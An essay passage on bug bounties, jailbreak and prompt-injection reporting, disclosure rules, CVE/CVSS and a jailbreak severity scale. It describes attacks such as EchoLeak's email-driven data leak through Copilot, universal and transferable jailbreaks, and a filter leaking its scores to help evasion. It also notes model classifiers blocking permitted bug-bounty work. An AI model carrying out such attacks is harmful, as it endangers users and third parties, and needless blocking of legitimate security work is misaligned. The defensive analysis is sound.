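If developers introduce 50 new flaws and fix a fifth of the existing ones each year, that level is 250. If a bounty doubles the fraction fixed, it falls to 125. A bounty can therefore lastingly reduce the number of flaws even though developers keep making mistakes, as long as the company keeps the bounty going and *r* is large enough to matter.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, doubted that looking for vulnerabilities was worthwhile. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), he examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several products as the products aged. If people were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, the rate of reports should have fallen, but his data couldn't rule out that it stayed constant for years.

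Rescorla also argued that finding flaws can do harm, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch before everyone has installed it. If the flaw was one of a huge number, attackers might never have found it otherwise, so reporting it could do more harm than good. Slammer fits this argument well, because it spread through a flaw that Litchfield had reported privately.

Ozment and Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability back to the version that introduced it. About 62% had been there since before the study began, and people reported these old flaws less and less often as time went on. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. (In Google's simulation of Android, half are gone after about 1.7 years.)

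OpenBSD's developers are unusually serious about security and were searching their own code, so this is close to a best case. The decline in reports could also mean that people lost interest in looking. Still, the study makes it plausible that a determined search slowly depletes the flaws in old code.

Microsoft fixed record numbers of flaws in 2026. The company can't have written ten times as many flaws as the year before, so most of them were probably there already, and people without the latest AI tools hadn't found them. A drop in reports therefore means only that people are running out of flaws they can find with their current tools, and a criminal with a better model may find many more.

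### Jailbreaks and endless rewording

Whether bounties can reduce the supply of jailbreaks depends on what counts as a separate flaw. If every successful prompt counts, *r* is practically zero and no bounty will ever use up the supply, because there are more ways to word a request than anyone could try. But one classifier update can stop many wordings of the same technique, and the number of distinct techniques could be small enough for a bounty to make a difference.

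Some evidence supports this. UK AISI's testers needed much longer to jailbreak the newer of the two systems they compared, and had to find a new technique. But this may have been due more to better safeguards than to fixing jailbreaks one by one. A study like Ozment and Schechter's, following one set of safeguards for years to see whether reports of new techniques decline, would be much more informative.

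It would also be hard to do, because labs replace their models quickly. OpenBSD's old code stayed in place while people searched it. A new model may lack some of the old flaws but have others that nobody has looked for, so *a* could be enormous. OpenAI opened a bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by the end of July the bounty covered only GPT-5.6. A discovery about one model does lasting good only if the lab saves the technique and trains and tests later models against it.

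Prompt injection can exploit both the model and the ordinary software around it. Bounties are unlikely to exhaust the ways of fooling the model, because planted instructions, like jailbreaks, can be reworded endlessly. Flaws in the surrounding software, such as a missing permission check, can run out like other software bugs.

On the other hand, Rescorla's point about costs is much weaker for models that a lab hosts, because every user gets the fix at once. A lab can therefore justify a jailbreak bounty with a much smaller benefit than a software company would have needed in 2004. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

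### What a bounty buys if the flaws never run out

A bounty can measure how hard a model is to break. If a lab offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and many capable people try for months without success, one is probably hard to find, whereas a successful claim on the first afternoon suggests the opposite. But an unclaimed reward proves little if the lab admitted only a handful of testers or if the best ones refused its terms.

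The supply of good testers may be a growing problem. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, told Fortune that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the firm's first public contest, in 2024, participants jailbroke models from every developer. Some open-source Chinese models fell within minutes, and the best-defended models usually fell within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an AI agent now takes more technical skill, because the tester may have to set up a website or a forum post for the agent to read. If a lab gets fewer reports than it did two years ago, part of the drop may be due to a shortage of testers rather than improvements in its model.

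A bounty also gives a lab early warning, because the lab can learn of a new jailbreaking technique from a tester instead of from the victim of a crime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also relay Anthropic's warning that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on a black market if there is no well-paid way to report it.

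Finally, the lab can train its classifiers on the reports. The first report of a technique is very valuable, but the lab can generate rewordings itself, so the fiftieth one it receives is almost worthless. This is another reason to reward new techniques generously.

While a model is still easy to break, its developer can get all of these benefits more cheaply in other ways. If outsiders can find universal jailbreaks for about $58 each, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5, the developer should run the same tests itself and fix what it finds before offering outsiders thousands of dollars. Otherwise it would mostly overpay for jailbreaks it could have found itself.

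### What the labs pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons. Anthropic began with an invitation-only program in 2024. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a May 2025 round in which invited participants attacked unreleased classifiers to try to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After a few days, a new program on Claude Opus 4 replaced that round. Anthropic also started accepting reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public sites.

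OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked for a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh conversation without setting off the company's moderation. OpenAI vets participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and smaller amounts, at its discretion, for partial success. It later doubled the top reward.

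After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for reporting jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. If Wang and colleagues are right about the two kinds of researcher, the channel will mostly attract people who come across a jailbreak during their normal work, because those who would have to spend weeks looking for one have little reason to do so without pay.

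| Program | What qualifies | Top payment | Who can take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Universal jailbreaks | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for biology questions | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Anyone |
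| OpenAI, November 2026 | Security vulnerabilities in its software | $172,000, including bonuses | Outside security researchers |
| Gray Swan contest, fall 2026 | Prompt injection | $300,000, shared among the winners | Public contest |

The largest individual reward in the table, described in Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), is for ordinary security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It does not cover jailbreaks of the model. Most critical flaws earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the reward for a biology jailbreak. Only exceptional ones can earn $100,000 or more, a base figure that ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* had already reported in March 2025. The main change in November was to the typical reward for medium, high and critical flaws, which more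 than quadrupled on average.

OpenAI has excluded jailbreaks from its ordinary bug bounty since starting it in 2023. It explained at the time that problems with model safety are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems, which accepts prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent or leaks the user's data (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI accepts only in occasional private campaigns like the one on biology.

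To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, an injection has to work at least half the time. This spares reviewers from investigating flukes, but it's a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, though it could do great harm if an attacker sent it to enough people. A better rule might require the researcher to show that the attack works repeatedly, and base the reward on how often it succeeds.

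Google also excludes jailbreaks from its bounties. It argues that fixing them takes long-term work, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. But a jailbreak can harm people outside the session, for example when someone uses the model to attack a hospital. The session argument would work better for most software, since someone who makes their own copy of a photo editor misbehave affects nobody else. As for impossibility, Google can't prevent all software vulnerabilities either, and it pays up to $101,010 for those.

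A company can exclude trivial jailbreak reports and still accept dangerous ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their bounty programs on weapons. OpenAI's examples of trivial reports are a model that uses rude language or repeats something anyone can find with a search engine. If most reports are like these, that would be a more convincing reason to exclude jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify excluding all of them.

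Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also exclude jailbreaks. SpaceXAI asks people to report them by email instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A company can respond properly to jailbreak reports without paying for them.

Google DeepMind and Meta do help pay for prompt injection attacks on their models. They sponsored Gray Swan's $300,000 contest along with Anthropic and another AI company, Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. It ran the contest in simulated environments, so a successful attack couldn't hurt a real user.

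### What 264 AI companies accept

These programs belong to a few of the largest developers. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 96 of them (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI or included AI products in their rules. Among the companies that make the models, about half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no public way to report a vulnerability.

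Piao and colleagues also report that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27%. These are percentages of the policies that mention each issue, not of all 264 companies or even the 48. Ten of the fourteen policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, and three of the eleven that mention jailbreaks accept those. So only about 4% of the companies explicitly accept reports of prompt injection, and about 1% explicitly accept jailbreaks. With numbers this small, the gap could close quickly. If three more of the eleven policies accepted jailbreaks, the figure for jailbreaks would rise to 55%.

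The difference is probably real, though, because it fits a wider pattern in the policies. Companies nearly always accept a report of an AI flaw if they can describe the flaw as a breach of an ordinary security rule. For example, all nine policies that mention unauthorized access to data accept reports of it. A planted instruction that makes an assistant leak someone's mail breaks a rule that companies had long before they had assistants. A jailbreak usually breaks no such rule, and teams run into the same difficulty when they try to fit jailbreaks into STRIDE.

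A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report about an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let planted instructions run commands on a user's computer. The figures also end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks. The figures are better evidence of how few companies had thought about the question than of how many would reject a researcher's report.

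Companies that build products on someone else's model may receive reports about flaws they can't fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either pass the reports on to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

Of the 33 programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same rewards as for other vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. No program offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious traditional vulnerabilities.

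### Reports written by AI

The time it took to write a report used to limit how many bad ones bounty programs received. AI removed that limit. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, send it to a dozen companies and hope that one of them pays. Wang and colleagues write that in 2025 such reports greatly increased reviewers' workload, sometimes to a critical degree.

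The work of reviewing bug reports falls almost entirely on the company. If each report takes an hour to review and one in five is real, the company spends five hours for each real flaw. If AI then quadruples the number of reports without adding any real flaws, that rises to 20 hours. Unlike a large company, a volunteer project can't hire more reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless reports.

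Large companies have had to change their programs too. GitHub, which hosts software code for millions of developers, now has separate public and private bounties, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A private bounty is open only to invited researchers, which keeps out most of the worthless reports but also excludes newcomers who have found a real flaw, probably including the lawyer from Melbourne.

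Anthropic instead requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and it can close theoretical or mistaken reports that come from AI or an automated scanner. A demonstration is a better test than asking who wrote the report, because a researcher may use AI to find a real flaw and describe it well. OpenAI now pays a bonus for high-quality reports and says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the flaw and develop a fix.

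AI has also become good at finding real flaws, and a company that receives a thousand correct reports has to pay for them and fix them all. It may also question paying outsiders to run a model that its own engineers could run. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test fixes. Yet the company raised its rewards, presumably because it expects skilled people to find flaws that its own search misses. Google's results support paying more for a few excellent reports, and GitHub's private program may serve the same purpose.

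The labs' own safeguards hinder some of this work. Anthropic lists bug bounties among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block for now. A researcher who has a company's permission to look for flaws in its software may therefore have to use a weaker model, or one from another lab, instead of Fable 5.

Fake reports should be less of a burden for jailbreak bounties, because a lab can run the submitted prompt and see whether the model answers. An automated system can do this for thousands of reports and discard those that fail. It's harder to tell whether an answer about biology would help someone make a weapon, since a wrong answer can look as alarming as a right one. The lab still needs an expert to judge that, and experts in biological weapons are scarcer than people who can read code.

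## Disclosure rules and severity scores

A bounty pays someone for reporting a flaw to one company, but it doesn't settle who else may learn about the flaw, or when. Most software researchers and vendors now follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a limited time for repair. They also share one system for naming flaws and another for scoring their severity. AI labs have only begun to build equivalents for jailbreaks.

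### From secrecy to deadlines

CERT/CC opened in 1988, weeks after the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. It took reports from researchers, passed them to vendors, and published an advisory once a fix was ready. Some researchers resented this arrangement because a vendor that never wrote a fix could keep its flaw secret indefinitely.

From 1993, people who found software flaws could also post them to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Many of its members favored full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details of a flaw, sometimes before the vendor knew about it. They argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already and that only embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors replied that the posts informed criminals who hadn't known about the flaws.

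The Slammer worm gave some support to the vendors' position on disclosure. Litchfield waited for Microsoft's patch before describing the flaw at Black Hat, but six months later he recognized his own demonstration code in the worm.

The two sides eventually compromised on deadlines. In 2000 CERT/CC began publishing most flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives vendors 90 days. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it on Patch Tuesday. Microsoft complained, and the next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that are about to release a patch.

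By Google's count, vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. In July 2025 the team started naming the affected company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It withholds the technical details until later.

### Does publication speed up patches?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor deciding when to release a patch. The vendor bears the full cost of hurrying, while its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. A disclosure deadline corrects part of this delay. In the model, giving the vendor more time also doesn't always lead to a better patch.

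In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day. For example, a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing its patch each day would take 50 days on average. If disclosure raised that chance to 5%, the average would fall to 20 days.

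This is good evidence, though researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, and those could differ from the rest in ways the records don't capture. The 2.5 figure measures the effect of publication itself. A vendor that knows a deadline is coming presumably hurries for the same reason, but we can't infer from that figure how much.

Disclosure that speeds up patches could still do more harm than good if it also leads to more attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw the public already knew about. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked, probably because attackers had learned about the flaw from the patch, and then gradually declined.

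### Shared names and scores

In the 1990s, security companies used different names for the same flaws, so a customer with two scanning tools couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same one. MITRE fixed this in 1999 with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw a number. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many other programs use, is CVE-2021-44228. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* reports an estimate that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable to it.

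The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. A rater answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs a password and whether the victim has to click on something. Scores of 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above, such as Log4Shell's 10, count as critical.

The current version bases its scores on expert comparisons rather than a simple sum of the answers. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the system's designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them. They used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe before assigning numbers.

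A CVSS score is a poor guide to what to fix first, because the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that CISA has stopped tying federal agencies' repair deadlines to CVSS and now uses a decision method that accounts for such facts.

### Why EchoLeak got a number and jailbreaks rarely do

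EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw that let an outsider's email leak a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this system like any other vulnerability. The security firm Aim Labs reported it privately in January, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft scored the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3. The process took about five months, longer than Project Zero would have allowed.

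Existing disclosure rules covered this flaw because it was in one product, it broke a rule about confidential data that everyone accepts, and Microsoft could confirm that the attack no longer worked. Microsoft had decided in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for serious flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, as was the case here. So labs hosting their own models doesn't by itself exclude jailbreaks from the CVE system.

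The bigger problem is that companies don't see jailbreaks as security flaws. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws from their disclosure programs. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the flaw, and two said they couldn't patch it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that a model can't be cleanly classed as "exploited" or "not exploited", because its answers vary. Users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the company changes the service.

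They count only two CVE numbers related to machine learning. They must be using a narrow definition, because EchoLeak has a CVE number too. One of the two is for a Proofpoint email filter that revealed its own scores, which an attacker could use to build a copy of the filter and learn what would get past it. A way of fooling a classifier can therefore get a CVE number when it depends on a definite mistake, such as exposing the scores. A jailbreak that relies on finding wording the classifier misses doesn't exploit a mistake of that kind.

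### The complaint against the labs

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that people who find jailbreaks have few places to report them, and that the labs that accept reports demand silence and grade the reports themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and has nowhere to explain how a jailbreak works.

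Some AI labs use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to keep researchers from discussing the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". These agreements have no end date, whereas under coordinated disclosure a researcher keeps quiet for a few months. They also leave it unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to OpenAI may tell Anthropic that it works on Claude too.

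Labs mostly grade reports against criteria that the researcher never sees. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that labs dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings, set their own timelines for fixes, and don't promise to act. Both authors suspect that some labs would rather not have a dangerous jailbreak on record, in case someone sues.

Much of this rests on the two men's experience, and an organization that tests models benefits when labs listen to testers. But anyone can check the wording of the agreements, and it is as restrictive as they say. Rules about publication are also patchy at other AI companies. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues found to mention AI, only 56% had a section on disclosure.

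Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other labs and publish it once they have coordinated the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, and wonder why the weapons program is still so closed. Pressure probably explains when Anthropic opened up, but there is also a reasonable case for treating weapons differently.

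### What would happen if someone published a jailbreak

When a researcher publishes the details of a software flaw after the patch is out, the people at risk are those who haven't installed it, and their number shrinks. A jailbreak can expose information that stays dangerous. If a model has explained how to make a chemical weapon, fixing the model doesn't make the explanation any less useful to a murderer. (Help with a cyberattack tends to go stale, because someone eventually patches the target.)

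Publishing the technique is also risky. Attackers could use it until the lab has a fix, and afterward they might get it working again with a small change or try it on another company's model.

But neither of these is a reason to hide that a jailbreak exists. OpenAI revealed in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, finding them took only hours. Customers and governments learned something important about the model from OpenAI's disclosure, while attackers gained very little. A permanent confidentiality agreement covering all findings protects the lab's reputation as well as the public.

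Barton-Cooper and Gleave would draw the line in a similar place. They want NDAs to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the lab has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected labs. In addition, they ask labs to

- publish grading criteria that an outside expert could apply, ideally with an independent appeal
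- accept reports all year round and for many kinds of harm, instead of opening a program for a month or two
- regularly share jailbreak data and defenses with each other.

They want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this later. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report by the same standard, notify all affected labs and the relevant governments at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected.

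These proposals are sensible, but a deadline can't work quite the same way for jailbreaks as it does for software. When Project Zero publishes an unpatched flaw, the owners of the affected computers can at least switch off the vulnerable feature, but a hospital has no such defense against a jailbreak of someone else's chatbot. Publishing the technique after 90 days would punish a slow lab mainly by endangering third parties.

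Project Zero's early announcements would suit jailbreaks better. A clearinghouse could publish that a certain lab has known about a universal jailbreak for 90 days and hasn't fixed it, without a word about how it works. Arora and colleagues found that publication of a flaw gets vendors moving, and some of that effect surely comes from embarrassment. (Some also comes from the fear that attackers will use the details, so the effect would probably be weaker.)

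### Jailbreaks that work on several labs' models

When several software vendors have the same flaw, it is usually because they share code, as with Log4Shell. AI models from different labs can share a jailbreak without sharing any code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) tested attacks developed on open models against closed ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Those models are long obsolete, but the gap between them shows that a jailbreak that works on one model may or may not work on another, so someone has to test it on each.

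At present, researchers have to alert other affected developers themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and colleagues told several companies about an attack that worked on their language systems. Boucher and colleagues got little response, and most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem at that time.

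The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use the agreement.

Sharing vulnerability reports might also lead labs to fix flaws faster. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang found that vendors patched sooner when more companies had the same flaw, even if those companies weren't their competitors. A lab that knew its rivals had received the same report might not want to be the last to fix the flaw.

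When several software vendors share a flaw, the first patch may reveal it to people who then attack the other vendors' customers, so the vendors often have to agree on a release date. Labs have an advantage here because they can update a classifier on their own servers without showing anyone what they changed. Each lab could fix its hosted models as soon as its fix was ready, and only publication would have to wait for the slowest lab.

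Embargoes work less well for open-weight models, because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The best option may be to keep the technique secret for as long as possible and warn people that the model is vulnerable.

### How FLARE-AI passes on a report

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, so that a researcher could fill in one form and send it to every organization that needs it. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Only three accepted anonymous reports. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), someone who wanted to warn a dozen organizations about the same flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms.

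The new form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and won't accept the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

After that, the reporter fills in at least six fields, including the affected system, a description of the flaw and the kind of harm it could do, and can fill in up to about 30. Labs want to know the exact version of the model and whether the reporter used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection, because they may need this to reproduce the flaw. The reporter can add steps for reproducing it, evidence, and any plans to publish. Recipients consider publication plans critical for deciding which reports to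 handle first, but among the other systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked about them.

In a sample report, a researcher extracts hidden parts of an OpenAI model by combining features OpenAI offers to paying customers. The researcher rates the severity high, explains which expectation the attack violates, and plans to publish within 30 days.

The reporter can download the finished report, which FLARE-AI doesn't store, or choose who should get it. If they choose CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, the system the center already uses for software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI incidents then review the report and, if it warrants action, contact all the affected developers and companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE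 number and publish a notice.

The labs' role is still small. Staff from seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, commented on early versions of the form, and Longpre and colleagues write that several organizations have committed to receiving reports through the system. But when it launched as a demonstration in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that it could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Commenting on a form is much easier than promising to fix the problems people report with it. CERT/CC could always pressure a slow software vendor by threatening to publish a flaw, but it would have to be careful about publishing a dangerous jailbreak.

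Sending a jailbreak to more recipients also makes it more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues plan to send developers the full technical details but send public databases only what is safe to publish. None of the three opening questions singles out information about weapons, though, and it would be wise to add one that does. Someone reporting a working jailbreak for biological weapons should probably send the details to as few people as possible and tell the other recipients only that the jailbreak exists.

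### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A clearinghouse would need a common way to grade what it receives. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for cyberattacks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other models already give attackers the same help | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
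| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential | It is already public |

The rater scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the rating stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0 (informational), however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

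Raters may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it if they think the total understates the danger. For example, the lab may have no quick way to fix the problem, or attackers may be able to combine the jailbreak with another one.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

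In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw would score very differently in December 2021 and today. In 2021 the capability gain would have been very large. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth, but raters could still have raised its severity level because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. Today the capability gain from the same behavior would be zero, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

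CVSS measures what an attacker can do to a vulnerable system, while the CJS scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, and an unpatched server is in as much danger as ever. But a CJS score can go out of date when another company releases a better model, so a jailbreak report should include the date of its rating and the names of the models the rater compared.

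### Problems with the scale

On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and higher once it is public, so publishing a technique raises its official severity. This is correct as a measure of immediate danger, but it also gives a lab that wants low scores another reason to ask researchers to stay silent, even though someone else may soon find the same technique.

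Adding up the scores is questionable too. It would make sense if each point stood for the same multiple of risk. Suppose every point doubled the danger. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would then be 2^8 = 256 times as dangerous as one at the bottom of all four axes, because adding the exponents is the same as multiplying the four risks. (The special rule for zero capability gain would still be necessary. On such a scale a zero means "no extra multiple", not "no danger", so the sum can't express that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing.)

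But nobody has shown that the points work this way. A broad, easy, public jailbreak that helps attackers slightly could get the same total as a hard-to-find one that gives expert-level help. Shostack objected to Microsoft's DREAD ratings for much the same reason. To deal with this problem in CVSS, experts compared whole groups of flaws, and Anthropic and its partners could do the same with far less work. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, there are 625 combinations to put in order, compared with 15 million in CVSS.

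The CJS scale also doesn't account for where a model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much worse in a model that can control a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The scale doesn't measure how many labs' models are affected either. Mozilla's AI bounty program, 0DIN, does. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the range of models and vendors affected, so a technique that works on all of them starts with 4 points out of 10. The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks, although the worst jailbreaks might involve biological weapons.

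The biggest problem is that labs would be grading jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber suggests handing the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws, so the suggestion isn't disinterested.)

Software vendors also often score their own flaws, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. This is tolerable because the vendor eventually publishes enough for outsiders to calculate their own score and object if the vendor's is too low. When an NDA covers everything about a jailbreak, outsiders can't check the lab's score this way.

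The Fable 5 dispute would have been a hard test for a shared severity scale. The capability gain from the jailbreak would score at or near zero on Anthropic's account and near the top on the administration's. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity was still contested. A shared scale wouldn't have made the two sides agree, but it would have directed them to the testable question of whether other models could do the same things.

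The answer to that question matters a great deal because, under the rule about zeros, a lab that scores the capability gain at zero never has to add up the other axes. Anthropic's ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent this. If an outside body could check only one of the four scores, it should check the capability gain, by giving the same task to other models and publishing which of them succeeded.

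## What pushes vendors to build in security

Reporting channels and severity scores help only if the company that receives a report has a reason to act on it. Through the 1990s, many software vendors had little reason to. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson drew mostly on economics to argue that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does.

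### Why it can pay to ship first

Anderson writes that when a US customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

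Software vendors were in the same position as the British banks, because most of the damage from a flaw fell on other people. Suppose that delaying a product to fix its flaws would cost the vendor *D* in lost sales. Releasing it now would cause expected damage *L*, and the vendor would bear a share *s* of that. The vendor does better by releasing the product now whenever

*D* > *s* × *L*

Waiting is better overall whenever the damage from shipping now, *L*, exceeds the cost of delay, *D*. Suppose delay would cost the vendor $20 million, and shipping now would cause $100 million in damage, of which the vendor bears a tenth. The vendor would lose $10 million by shipping and $20 million by waiting, so it ships.

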